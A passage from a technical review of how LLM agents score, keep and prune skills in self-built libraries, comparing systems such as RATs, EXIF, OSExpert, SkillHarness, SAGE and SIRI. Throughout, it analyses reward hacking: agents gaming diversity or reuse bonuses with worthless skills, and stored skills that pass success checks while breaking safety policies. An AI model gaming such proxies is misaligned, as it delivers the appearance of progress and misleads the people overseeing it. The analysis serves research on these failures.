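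Suppose the four candidate skills have true values to the player of 3 for the attack, 2 for ending the turn, and 0 for both the menu skill and the renamed duplicate. The sum with diversity doubled scores them 2.9, 2.7, 2.6 and 1.45, respectively. This ranking is consistent with the true values, so the sum is unhackable on this set. The definition allows the sum to give different scores to the two worthless skills.

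Suppose the agent finds a fifth skill, which shows grid lines on the map with one click. It scores 0.5 for diversity, 1 for efficiency and 1 for consistency. Its weighted sum is 3.0, so it beats the attack, although it is useless to the player. It also wins under the plain sum (2.5) and the product (0.5).

An agent that selects skills and never retrains meets some of the conditions under which the theorem guarantees that a good proxy exists. At any moment it has a finite library, and if it always picks the top-scoring skill, it has a finite set of policies. But SAG-Agent picks skills with varying probabilities, which brings back random mixtures, and any agent that keeps generating skills keeps enlarging its set of policies. The theorem also doesn't identify the good proxy, and an engineer would need to know the true ranking to recognise it. Skalse and colleagues also assume that a reward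 depends only on the current state and action, whereas a diversity score also depends on what is in the library.

They admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, even if the agent would never find either policy, so a hackable proxy may do no harm in practice. They suggest preventing gaming by limiting the available policies or the optimisation. Choosing among a few stored skills without retraining already limits the optimisation.

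*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a less strict definition, in which a proxy has to correlate with the true reward only in the situations that an existing base policy encounters. Gaming is judged against the same base policy. For a skill library, the natural base policy is the same agent without the library. The comparison would be simple to run, but it would require measuring the true reward in both conditions.

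### What skills learned without a reward can cover

Even if nothing games the diversity term and the agent collects skills that behave differently, the library might still lack the skills that a later task needs. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) studied this problem in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* for methods that maximise mutual information between skills and states, the family that includes DIAYN.

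A policy can be described by the share of time it spends in each state. In a game with three states, every policy is a point in a triangle, and the policies the game's rules allow form a shape with corners. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one of the best policies lies at a corner, and every corner is best for some reward. Maximising mutual information pushes skills as far as possible from their average, so the skills end up at corners too.

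Every skill such a method learns is therefore optimal for some reward. This is a weak guarantee, because a skill that keeps a menu open is optimal when the agent is rewarded for open menus.

The method also misses most of the corners. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, apart from some special cases, it finds at most as many distinct skills as there are states. Each skill it uses has to be equally far from the average, so each new skill adds a condition that the average must meet. Once these conditions fully determine the average, asking for more skills only produces copies. There can be as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. With 10 states and 4 actions, there can be up to 1,048,576 corners but at most 10 skills. In one example with three states, the method found only two skills.

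They also proved a more encouraging result. If the agent can adapt after learning the reward, the average behaviour of its skills is the best starting point, in the sense that it minimises the loss when an opponent picks the reward that suits the agent least. But the proof assumes an idealised form of adaptation, in which the agent moves directly to a new distribution over states and is penalised for the distance. In real training, the agent has to change its network's weights and explore to find out what the changes do.

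Few of these conditions hold for an agent like the Bottom-Up Agent. Its diversity score isn't mutual information, so the limit of one skill per state doesn't apply. Its skills are short sequences that it can chain together, so the library can produce behaviour that no single skill contains. It never retrains, so it doesn't adapt in the way the encouraging result requires. It can only choose among the skills it has, build new ones or rewrite old ones. But its skills, too, can be as different as possible and still leave out the one that the next task needs.

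One way to get better coverage is to make novelty a condition for entry instead of adding it to a score. *SCALAR* applies this rule using a language model that proposes skills and reinforcement learning that trains them. Each new skill must start from a state the agent can reach by combining its existing skills and end in a state those skills can't reach. The system collected diamonds in 86.3% of attempts in Crafter, a survival game. High scores on other terms can't make up for failing to reach a new state, so the rule would reject both the menu skill and the renamed monument skill. It would still admit the grid lines unless the state was defined to exclude them.

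## Whether these scores steer an agent without a task reward

The theorems about hackable rewards leave open whether diversity, efficiency and consistency are useful in practice. Experiments could settle this by changing only the agent's score. In several recent experiments, agents practised without assigned tasks, and researchers then tested their skills on new tasks. But most of these experiments changed several parts of the agent at once, and the agents started with different amounts of knowledge about their environments.

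### Human knowledge without a task reward

Suppose two agents play Civilization V without seeing the game's score. One earns a reward for every pixel that changes. The other uses a language model to assess whether its last skill made progress. The language model was almost certainly trained on strategy guides and players' arguments about when to found a second city, so its answers draw on what many people have learned from playing. The second agent therefore learns with human advice, unlike the first, even though neither has a task reward.

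Klissarov and colleagues' NetHack agents did well on Llama 2's preferences alone, and SAG-Agent did badly without GPT-4o's judgements. In both cases the useful signal came from a model trained on text about games, so neither result shows what novelty could do alone. Engineers also add knowledge when they list which effects count or supply ready-made routines.

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), a 2023 system by Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune, used this kind of knowledge deliberately. It started from learning progress, which favours tasks that an agent is getting better at. But a large environment offers endless learnable but trivial variants, like the renamed cities described earlier. OMNI therefore also asked a language model which tasks were interesting, given what the agent could already do, and the agent practised tasks that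 were both learnable and interesting.

The language models of 2023 were much weaker than today's, but the idea is still a good way to deal with trivial variants. A language model already has some basis for ranking a new building above a new city name. The drawback is that the agent inherits the model's preferences. If an environment is unlike anything people have written about, the model has little basis for deciding what is interesting there.

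### RATs: choosing practice by novelty and learnability

A robot experiment gives the clearest comparison between an intrinsic score and random practice. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces RATs (Robotics Agent Teams), in which language models write programs that control a robot arm. For 50 rounds in a simulator, the system sets its own practice tasks, such as lifting a tissue box, and saves useful functions from its programs in a library. The researchers then freeze the library and test the robot on tasks it hasn't seen.

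In each round a language model proposes several practice tasks, and the system picks the task $\tau$ with the highest product of novelty and learnability:

$$\mathcal{N}(\tau)\cdot\mathcal{F}(\tau), \qquad \mathcal{N}(\tau) = \frac{1}{|O \times S|}\sum_{(o,s)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(o,s)+1}}, \qquad \mathcal{F}(\tau) = 4\bar{r}\,(1-\bar{r})$$

$O$ is the set of objects in the task, $S$ is the set of skills it requires, and $n(o,s)$ is the number of times the agent has tried skill $s$ on object $o$. If the agent has tried one of a task's two skills on its only object three times and the other never, the novelty is the average of 0.5 and 1, or 0.75.

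$\bar{r}$ is the average estimated success rate of the required skills. Learnability is 0 when the skills always fail or always work, and reaches its maximum of 1 when they work half the time. The estimate is the lower end of a confidence interval, so that one lucky success doesn't make a skill look reliable. A lifting skill that had worked 5 times out of 12 (0.42) got an estimate of 0.19, which gave a learnability of 0.62.

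A skill that always does what its descriptor states gets a perfect consistency score, but a practice task that uses only such skills gets a learnability of 0. Both rules make sense, because an agent should keep its reliable skills and practise its unreliable ones. The learnability formula has no efficiency term.

Zhang and colleagues report one of the system's choices in full, from round 15 of practice in a simulated home. The model proposed five tasks, and the system rejected one that the simulator didn't support. The other four all had a novelty of 1.0, so the choice depended only on learnability. Lifting a tissue box scored 0.62, two drawer tasks scored 0.36 each, and putting a cloth in a drawer scored 0.19. The prompt already included an instruction to vary proposals from the last ten attempts, which may be why the novelty scores didn't differ. The robot then failed four times to lift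 the box, and the system drafted a new function for centring its grip.

The system uses the formula to choose what to practise, but what enters the library depends mostly on a success check. After each attempt, a verifier tests whether the robot achieved its goal, and the system extracts functions from the programs that succeeded. It also drafts some functions after failures. Every new function starts as "experimental". The system promotes it if it has at least three uses and a success rate of at least 50%, and hides it from planning if it has at least ten uses and a success rate of 20% or less.

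The verifier checks the simulator's internal state when it can, for example, whether the butter is on the plate when that is the robot's goal. This gives the agent a dependable success signal for many of the goals it sets itself, even though it has no task reward during practice. An agent that plays a commercial game through screenshots has only a judge's opinion of whether it succeeded.

### How much the choice of practice adds

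The main test used LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 60 tasks and ten starting positions for each. CaP-Agent0, an agent that writes robot programs without any practice, succeeded in 23.2% of trials, and RATs succeeded in 43.8%. This gain of 20.6 percentage points mixes two changes, because RATs also plans, checks and retries more carefully than CaP-Agent0 does. Zhang and colleagues separated them by testing each system with three kinds of practice:

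| System used in the test | No practice | Random practice | Practice chosen by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Agent0 | 23.2% | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| Full RATs system | 36.3% | 38.3% | 44.3% |

Better planning and checking alone added 13.1 points. Chosen practice added 9.1 points to CaP-Agent0, while the same 50 rounds of randomly sampled tasks added only 1.5. Chosen practice therefore beat random practice by 7.6 points with CaP-Agent0, and it beat random practice by 6.0 with the full system.

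Each CaP-Agent0 figure comes from 600 trials, so the 7.6-point gap is almost three standard errors if the trials are independent. The full system had only 300 trials per figure, and its 6.0-point gap is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Trials that share a library aren't fully independent, because one bad function can make many of them fail.

The advantage of chosen practice was also concentrated in tasks that test handling of different objects. With CaP-Agent0, chosen practice led to 49% success on the two groups of these tasks, against 24% for random practice. On the four groups that test different goals and spatial arrangements, chosen practice averaged 24% and random practice 25%. The novelty score might favour objects because it counts object–skill pairs, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

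The comparison with random practice also doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because the random version replaced the whole process of choosing tasks, including the language model's reading of the scene, the record of recent attempts and the instruction to explore. The model's own judgement about what was worth trying could explain much of the gain. Testing the formula would require choosing at random among the same proposals, and then removing novelty and learnability one at a time. Neither ablation that Zhang and colleagues report does this.

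Extra computing alone does not explain why practice helps. The 50 rounds of practice used about 30 million tokens, or half a million for each of the 60 test tasks. CaP-Agent0 normally used about 1.6 million tokens per task over 10 turns. With 15 turns but without the practised skills, it reached 26.0%, well below the 32.3% it reached in 10 turns with them.

Practised skills can also make an agent worse at some tasks. In MolmoSpaces, the simulated home environment, giving them to CaP-Agent0 raised success at closing things from 36% to 62% but lowered success at picking things up from 23% to 14%. The average rose from 21.0% to 25.8%. The final library had 27 learned skills, and the full system used 14 of them across 400 trials. More than half of its calls were to functions that locate objects, which are useful for almost any task.

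Skills from LIBERO-PRO also helped in RoboSuite, a different simulator, where CaP-Agent0's success rate rose from 40.3% to 49.1%. A physical robot succeeded in 31 of 80 trials with the skills and 24 of 80 without them, but chance could easily explain that difference. Neither test included skills from random practice, so the results show that practised skills can transfer, but not that how the practice was chosen affects transfer.

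### Acting first and naming the task afterwards

RATs picks a goal before the robot moves, which works only if the language model can tell roughly what is possible. *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests the opposite order. In its method, EXIF, a model called Alice explores with no specific goal, then writes an instruction describing what each run achieved. Another model, Bob, trains on these pairs of instructions and runs. Alice then evaluates Bob's attempts, writes feedback on what Bob can't yet do, and uses that feedback to guide further exploration.

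EXIF trains its skills into Bob's weights instead of storing them in a library. Alice was GPT-4o, and Bob was an open model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The environments were WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description, and the survival game Crafter.

Human knowledge was an unreliable guide to which tasks were possible. When Alice proposed tasks before exploring, fewer than 30% of the resulting examples were valid, meaning that the instruction was feasible and the run matched it. When Alice explored first, 85% were valid in WebShop and 70% in Crafter. One rejected proposal was to smelt raw beef into cooked beef using coal in a furnace, which makes sense in Minecraft but is impossible in Crafter.

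The results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which had the same number of training examples in all three trained versions, were:

| Bob's training | WebShop reward | WebShop success rate | Crafter skills, out of 22 | Crafter progress in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 5.0% | 9 | 11.6% |
| Alice proposes tasks, then acts | 38.6 | 6.6% | 10 | 24.5% |
| Alice acts, then describes | 42.1 | 6.6% | 11 | 26.2% |
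| Alice acts, then describes, with feedback | 52.6 | 12.4% | 15 | 30.4% |

Exploring first produced far more valid examples than proposing first, but only slightly better agents. It raised WebShop reward by 3.5 points, about 1.5 standard errors, and the difference on Crafter was smaller than its standard error. Feedback helped more, adding 10.5 points of WebShop reward.

That feedback depended on a task reward in WebShop, where Yang and colleagues ran Bob on 50 validation tasks, used the shop's reward to separate successes from failures, and showed Alice examples of both. Crafter is a better test of learning without a task reward because Alice only watched Bob try to survive. With feedback, Bob learned 15 skills instead of 11, and progress in a single long run rose by 4.2 points, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference.

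No intrinsic score determined what entered the training data. In Crafter, a hand-written rule split long runs wherever the agent's health, inventory or surroundings changed, and kept the last four steps of each segment. This resembles the Bottom-Up Agent's requirement of a visible change. In WebShop, every exploration run became a training example, and the only check on whether an instruction described its run was Alice's own reading of that run.

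Yang and colleagues found that Bob did nearly as well in WebShop when Qwen2.5-7B played both roles as when GPT-4o played Alice, which suggests that Alice didn't need much specialised knowledge. But untrained GPT-4o did poorly at WebShop, with an average reward of 16.5, so the larger model had little useful knowledge to contribute.

### Exploring software one menu at a time

A software interface has a limited number of buttons and menus, so an agent can try to visit them all instead of scoring how new each action is. *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before trying the next. The agent lists the visible buttons, opens one, lists what appears, and continues until it reaches a completed function, such as inserting a table. It then restarts the program, replays the recorded actions to the last branching point and takes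 another branch.

After each step, a judge (GPT-5 in one version, the smaller Qwen-3-VL-8B in the other) decides whether the agent has finished a function, reached an intermediate state or made an error. A completed function becomes a skill with a short description of how and when to use it. After an error, the agent revises its attempt and tries again, and if the errors persist it records the function as one it can't perform. The judge therefore decides what to store, and the search order replaces a diversity score.

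Liu and colleagues tested the skills on 113 demanding tasks in six environments. They built one, a word processor called MiniWord, with an unusual layout so that agents couldn't rely on what they had learned about familiar programs. On MiniWord, OSExpert succeeded in 37% of attempts, against 6% for the best of five other agents. On long tasks in the image editor GIMP, the figures were 33% and 6%. Knowledge from human text and demonstrations wasn't enough for these interfaces, and exploration provided much of the missing knowledge.

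The experiment doesn't show that depth-first search was responsible, because the main comparisons include no agent that explored at random or proposed its own tasks. Part of the skill set also came from the researchers, who wrote a database of fine-grained actions, such as tracing an object's outline, for the agent to try when ordinary clicks failed. Without it, success on fine-grained tasks fell from 28% to 14% in GIMP and from 26% to 10% in LibreOffice. The choice of model for exploration mattered much less. GPT-5 with a specialised interface model produced almost the same results as Qwen-3-VL-8B alone.

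Chen, Yi and colleagues (2026) use something closer to a diversity term in *SkillHarness*. They sort computer skills into nine categories, including search, edit, sort and delete, and estimate which ones the library covers by searching its descriptions for keywords. A language model then proposes goals, giving priority to missing categories. Like a list of which effects count, the categories prevent the agent from collecting endless variants but also limit what it can discover, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

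SkillHarness stores knowledge from a run only if a model decides that the run contains something new. The model reviews which steps succeeded, which failed and where the agent met risks, such as a web page with hidden malicious instructions. SkillHarness therefore uses success and novelty as conditions for storing knowledge instead of adding them into one score.

The same system also learned from assigned training tasks, which improved its results more than self-chosen practice did. On ST-WebAgentBench, which tests whether agents follow a site's policies, self-chosen practice raised the success rate from 15.3% to 33.2%, and assigned tasks raised it from 17.5% to 38.9%. On WASP, which tests resistance to malicious instructions, self-chosen practice raised the rate from 57.1% to 79.8%, and assigned tasks raised it from 56.4% to 85.0%. Self-chosen practice gave about four fifths of the gain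 from assigned tasks, but this is a loose estimate because the two settings used different sets of test tasks and had slightly different baselines.

Some of the gain probably does not come from the stored skills. On WASP, removing the stored action sequences left success at 79.8%, and removing the stored strategies lowered it only to 78.6%. No ablation removed all learned skills while keeping the rest of the system, so the planner alone might produce much of the rise from 57.1%.

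Chen and colleagues also tested SkillWeaver, an earlier web agent that learns from tasks it sets itself. Its skills lowered success on ST-WebAgentBench from 15.3% to 12.3% but raised it on WASP from 57.1% to 77.4%. They observed that agents choosing their own goals often learned long, narrow procedures that later tasks rarely needed. A diversity score wouldn't correct this, since a narrow procedure is usually unlike the other skills in the library.

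### Systems that keep the task outcome

Much of the recent work on training agents with skill libraries keeps a task reward and uses it in different places. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, use it to train the model. Their method, SAGE, gives an agent two similar tasks in a row, and skills from the first are available in the second. The rewards for the two tasks are

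$$R^1 = r^1 + [r^1{=}1]\,[r^2{=}1]\,u, \qquad R^2 = r^2 + [r^2{=}1]\,u$$

$r^1$ and $r^2$ are the two task outcomes, from 0 to 1. Each bracket is 1 if the task was a complete success and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is 1 if the agent used a skill from the first task in the second. If both tasks succeed and the agent reuses a skill, each reward is 2. If the agent reuses a skill and fails the second task, it earns no bonus, so calling useless functions can't make up for failure. An agent could still wrap a trivial step in a function and call it again while succeeding at the second task.

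SAGE saves any skill whose code runs without an error. The task reward doesn't decide what enters the library, but it trains the model to write and use better skills. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone-style apps, SAGE completed 72.0% of tasks, against 69.2% for a model trained on task outcomes without a library. It completed every task in 60.7% of scenarios (sets of three similar tasks), against 51.8%. When Wang and colleagues removed the reuse bonus and trained on outcomes alone, the model completed 69.8% of tasks and every task in 55.4% of scenarios. A bonus for using the library can therefore improve results, but the model received this bonus only when it completed the task.

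Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, use the task outcome at every stage. Their agent stores a skill only after succeeding at the task it came from. Each stored skill has a utility $U$, a running average of the outcomes of tasks for which the agent retrieved it. The reward for writing a new skill is

$$R = r - \max_{s} U(s)$$

where $r$ is the outcome of the current task and the maximum is over the skills the agent retrieved for it. If the best retrieved skill has a utility of 0.9, success earns only 0.1. If the best has a utility of 0.3, success earns 0.7. The formula gives little credit for skills in areas the library already handles well, which is the job of a diversity term. But it measures redundancy by results, so renaming a skill or adding pointless clicks earns nothing extra.

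The formula rewards the run that produced a skill, since the new skill's performance is not yet known. A lucky success can therefore earn credit for a bad skill. Ouyang and colleagues tested SkillOS on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks. The full system succeeded in 97.5% of attempts, and the version without a library in 80.9%. Removing only the reward for writing skills lowered success to 94.9%, and removing only the reward for choosing them lowered it to 94.0%. Most of the library's benefit remained when either reward was removed, though the agent still trained on task outcomes in both cases.

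A more direct measure of a skill's value is to run the same task with and without it. *SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for skills that an agent writes from its own successful runs. If the agent succeeds in five of eight runs with the retrieved skills and three of eight without them, the difference of 0.25 updates the running score of every retrieved skill. The system promotes candidates whose score rises high enough and retires those whose score stays negative. It later trains the useful behaviour into the model and discards the skill library. The paper's title uses "intrinsic skills" to mean skills the agent wrote itself, and every score still depends on task outcomes.

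SIRI succeeded on 81.3% of WebShop tasks, compared with 72.8% for the same training method without skills. When He and colleagues skipped the initial training and had the agent write skills from the start, the success rate was 71.1%. This suggests that an agent needs some competence before its own experience is worth saving, which is a problem for agents that start with neither competence nor a task reward.

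Work from October 2026 still relies on verified outcomes. *Two Birds with One Stone* (2026) trains a model to retrieve and use skills, and rewards it only for a correct final answer. It deliberately gives no bonus for retrieving the "right" skill, because another skill might work as well. *SkillScaffold* (2026) ranks candidate skills by whether they make the model's known successes more likely and its known failures less likely. If no candidate has a positive score, the agent works without a skill.

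### Whether self-written skills help

In the SkillsBench results described earlier, models got no benefit from skills they had written without trying them out. SAGE's agents test their functions as they work, and Wang and colleagues compared each stage of training with and without the library:

| Stage of training | Tasks completed: with library | Tasks completed: without | All three tasks completed: with library | All three tasks completed: without |
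|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.7% | 34.7% | 19.6% | 14.9% |
| After imitating Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.2% | 54.8% | 41.7% | 39.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 72.0% | 71.4% | 60.7% | 54.8% |

The library barely changed how many tasks the trained agents completed. With the library, the agent trained with reinforcement learning took fewer steps per task (12.1 instead of 16.0) and was more likely to complete all three tasks in a scenario.

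These figures imply that successes and failures became more concentrated by scenario. In the scenarios that the final agent didn't fully complete, it succeeded at about 29% of tasks with the library and 37% without it. A plausible explanation is that three similar tasks now share one function. If the function is right, all three succeed, but the agent may repeat any mistake in it.

An agent can also pass a success check in ways its users wouldn't accept. Chen and colleagues reviewed the skills of ASI, an earlier system that learns from successful runs on assigned tasks, and found that 12 of its 16 skills broke the safety policies of ST-WebAgentBench. SkillHarness, which also learns from failures and detected risks, had 1 such skill out of 46. Task success is a better measure of usefulness than diversity or brevity, but it is still a proxy.

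### What the experiments isolate

Intrinsic scores and success checks did different jobs in these systems:

| System | What chose the practice | What decided which skills to keep |
|---|---|---|
| RATs | Novelty times learnability, applied to a model's proposals | Mostly success at the agent's own goal |
| EXIF | A model's free exploration, then its feedback | A rule that detected changes in Crafter, and no check in WebShop |
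| OSExpert | Depth-first search of the interface | A judge's verdict that a function was complete |
| SkillHarness | Coverage of nine categories | A model's verdict on success and novelty |
| SAGE | Assigned tasks | Code that ran without errors |
| Skill1 | Assigned tasks | Task success |
| SIRI | Assigned tasks | Task success, then gains over runs without the skill |

The best evidence for an intrinsic score therefore concerns its use in choosing what to practice. RATs' advantage of 6 to 8 points over random practice came from a system that kept almost only what had worked. If the same novelty score had also decided what to keep, the library could have filled up with unusual failures, but none of these experiments tests that.

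Evidence also supports success checks, but in SAGE, Skill1 and SIRI they measured success at an assigned task. The systems without assigned tasks checked whether the agent had achieved goals it chose or recognised for itself. Such a check can show that a robot lifted a tissue box, but not whether lifting tissue boxes will be useful later. RATs avoided this problem partly by practising in the same kinds of environment it would face in the test.

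No ablation in these studies, or in the Bottom-Up Agent and SAG-Agent studies, starts with diversity, efficiency and consistency scores and removes them one at a time. SAG-Agent's ablation comes closest. It removed novelty and a match with the predicted effect, but it had no efficiency term and removed the match together with the judgement of progress.

The missing experiment needs to compare at least four versions of one agent, one with all three terms and three that each leave out a different term, with the same model, search method and budget. Adding a version that keeps skills at random and another with no library would show whether the scores help at all. The test should use held-out tasks whose outcomes a program can check but the agent never sees during practice.

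The experiment would also need to be larger than those so far. Each version needs about 1,050 independent trials to detect a 6-percentage-point difference between success rates near 40%, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of finding the difference if it exists. Zhang and colleagues ran 300 for each version of their full system. Each version would also need several separate practice runs, because trials that use the same library share its flaws.

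## How the scores change meaning as the library grows

Even if such an experiment showed that the three scores help, the result would apply to one library size, one version of the environment and one judge. The scores begin to drift when any of these changes. Unlike gaming, drift can make a score wrong even if it was right when the agent computed it. The Bottom-Up Agent's runs were too short to show much drift, so most of the evidence comes from other agents, nearly all of which had a task score.

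### The order of discovery

A diversity score depends on what the library already holds. Suppose the score is the distance between a skill's effect and the nearest stored effect, from 0 to 1, and any skill scores 1 when the library is empty. These invented scores show what happens to three candidates as the agent stores other skills:

| The agent has just stored | "Order a granary" | "Attack with an archer" | "Rename the capital" |
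|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "Order a monument" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| "Move a warrior" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| "Attack with a warrior" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The archer attack loses nine tenths of its score, although the skill itself hasn't changed. Renaming the capital keeps its score of 0.8 because the agent has stored nothing like it. If a skill needs 0.5 to enter the library, renaming is the only candidate that still qualifies after three discoveries. An odd skill now scores highest because the agent has already stored the basic moves.

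The order in which the agent finds skills also affects which ones it stores. Suppose three skills move a scout 3, 6 and 9 tiles north, and the agent stores a skill only if it ends at least 4 tiles from where every stored skill ends. If the agent finds the 6-tile skill first, it rejects the other two and has one skill. If it finds the 3-tile skill first, it can also store the 9-tile skill and have two.

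Rescoring stored skills can also lead an agent to delete too many. If the library holds both the monument and granary skills, each now scores 0.3 because of the other, so an agent that deletes everything below 0.35 in one pass loses both. It needs to delete one, then rescore the other before deciding whether to delete it.

A falling diversity score doesn't always mean the library is getting worse. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent's library grew from 5 skills to 41 on one set of questions and to 235 on a broader one. The paper attributes better performance to the increasingly crowded library, because a new task is more likely to resemble a stored skill.

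A library can also grow without a reward for unusual skills. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Designer-RSI*, built a graphic-design agent that drafts a new skill only after the same unmet need has come up three times in design requests. Measured by embeddings of the skill descriptions, the new skills had a median distance of 0.215 from the original ones, while the original skills were typically 0.158 from their nearest neighbours. Waiting for a need to recur gave the agent skills unlike its original ones and kept out skills for one-off needs. An agent without users could count how often it meets a screen that no stored skill suits.

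### Rewritten and merged descriptors

As discussed earlier, an agent that rewrites a descriptor after every run never records a failure. Merging skills has a subtler effect. Suppose the monument skill has worked in 19 of 20 runs and the granary skill in 11 of 20. The agent merges them into "order a building", keeps the monument clicks and adds the records together, giving 30 successes in 40, a 75% rate that describes neither skill. The judge will now also accept a barracks as a match, so the consistency score can rise while the agent becomes less able to predict what it will get.

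Repeated small edits can do similar damage even when each one fixes something. *SKILL-KD* (2026) examined the edit histories of skills for reading documents and working with spreadsheets. One spreadsheet skill had grown to 2,930 words and 50 rules, some tied to particular cells such as P6:Q6. One edit fixed a real failure but weakened a correct method for calculating tiered bonuses. Edits like these would pass a check that covers only the latest case.

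An engineer can limit the damage by keeping old versions, which the Bottom-Up Agent's developers, Du and colleagues, mention only as future work.

### Interfaces and judges that change

A game update that moves a button can break every recording that clicks it. The best measurements of this problem come from software projects, whose releases document what changed. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) took skills written for one release of a project and checked them against the next, covering 105 releases of 57 projects. Every release made some of the skills' text wrong, with a median of 92 outdated lines, yet the outdated skills still loaded without warning. The researchers selected these releases, so an ordinary update may do less harm.

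The researchers then gave six leading models the official list of code changes and asked them to update the skills. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of outdated lines a model changed with the share of its changes that were needed. The scores ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%. Models either missed affected files or edited too much. People often don't maintain skills either. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found that 53% of skills developers had adopted from elsewhere received no later updates.

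After a website changes, agents that reuse old experience can do worse than agents that learn afresh. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) let web agents learn on version 15.7 of GitLab, a site for managing software projects, and then tested them on versions 16.11 and 18.9. Other systems that reused their old experience did 10.6 to 14.4 percentage points worse than when they learned afresh on the new version. By the same comparison, SKILL.nb lost 1.7 points on one version and gained 0.6 on the other. It stores each step of a skill as a written instruction, with code where the code has proved reliable, and checks the page before and after running the code. If a check fails, the agent follows the written instruction for that step, so a moved button doesn't make the whole skill fail.

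An agent can also look for broken assumptions before it uses a skill. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts from each skill's text its assumptions about outside software and tests only those. The system raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, and it caught 76% of known failures. A recorded click has no text to extract assumptions from, but an agent could save a small picture of the button with the recording and look for it before clicking.

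Replacing the judge changes what every score means. If a lenient judge gave the monument skill 0.9 and a stricter one gives a new skill 0.7, the agent will prefer the older skill even if the new one is just as good. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, describes a remedy in which each stored conclusion expires when the evaluator that produced it changes. Even an unchanged judge can be inconsistent. The Designer-RSI team found that its judge's numerical scores drifted between runs, so the team relied on side-by-side comparisons to decide which changes to accept.

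### Pruning with the score that admitted the skill

Pruning can remove a bad skill that got in by luck, but not one that got in because the judge makes the same mistake every time. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, a judge with 9% error rates admitted about 46 accurate skills and 86 with false descriptors. Suppose half of the false ones passed by chance and the other half because of a mistake the judge always repeats. The agent then rechecks every skill with the same judge and deletes any that fail:

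| | Accurate | False, passed by chance | False, passed by a repeated mistake | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At admission | 46 | 43 | 43 | 65% |
| After one recheck | 42 | 4 | 43 | 53% |
| After five rechecks | 29 | 0 | 43 | 60% |

The first recheck helps, but later ones mostly delete good skills, because the judge wrongly fails 9% of them each time. Waiting for several failures before deleting a skill would slow that loss but leave the 43 false skills in the library.

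A crude score can also remove skills for no good reason. *Beyond Gain* (2026) compared rules for retiring skills that a model no longer needs. One rule counted a trial as a pass only if it got full marks on every item. For 28 of the 31 skills it retired, no trial passed in either of the conditions being compared, so the rule registered no difference. The retirements did not measurably lower the benchmark score, but deleting every skill lowered it by 19.1 points.

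Pruning works better with evidence from outside the original score. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, retired skills according to task outcomes and capped the library's size, which raised the share of tasks solved on the first attempt from 25.8% to 58.4%. Retiring skills too early did harm, so *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) protects new skills until they have enough of a record. It also permanently bars any candidate similar to a skill it has removed as harmful, which would make the mistake permanent if a faulty score or a temporary bug caused the removal.

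These remedies require a trustworthy measure of success. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Grades the Grader?* that systems for revising their own skills are designed on the assumption that such a measure already exists, and that many applications don't have one.

### The cost of a larger library

Each new skill also makes the others harder to find. Li reports that a model chose the right skill 96–98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills, 92% from 64, 78% from 128 and 64% from 256. Grouping skills into a hierarchy postponed the drop. None of the three terms measures this loss of accuracy, so a skill can keep a perfect consistency score while the agent chooses it less often as the library grows.

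*Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. Performance dropped between 1 and 10 skills, then changed little. Most failures happened because the model called no skill, and fewer because it chose the wrong one. This pattern differs from Li's but doesn't contradict it, because the libraries in *Skill-Use* were much smaller than those where Li reports the steepest fall.

The quality of the skills matters as well as their number. In *Selm* (2026), adding five skills to a library of five left accuracy on spreadsheet tasks at 17.5%. Accuracy rose to 30.0% in the next round, when the system added two more skills and lowered its confidence in four. *SkillOps* (2026) tested libraries that grew from 200 to 2,000 skills while the share of degraded skills rose from 15% to 90%. Its agent, which removes degraded skills before searching, succeeded on 80.5% of tasks at the largest size,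 more than 31 percentage points ahead of the next-best agent. Because size and the share of degraded skills increased together, the gap doesn't show how much harm size does by itself.

### Mistakes in a shared library

With a private library, one agent's mistake affects only that agent. In the shared library planned for the Bottom-Up Agent, a skill is removed only after several agents have scored it badly. But if they all use the same model as judge, their agreement adds little evidence that the skill is bad.

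*OpenKAGE* (2026) describes a group of agents that share skills as code. A model writes each skill from programs that ran successfully and that it judges to have achieved their aim, but no independent test checks that judgement. The model can also combine several successful fragments into a function that the system hasn't run as a whole, so a skill can reach the whole group before anyone tests it. Other agents' use of the skill then provides daily measurements, but only the agent that created it may revise or retire it.

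*SkillFlow* (2026) found that when an agent stores an incorrect skill, the error often carries over to later tasks. The paper attributes this partly to the model's difficulty escaping its own reasoning.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

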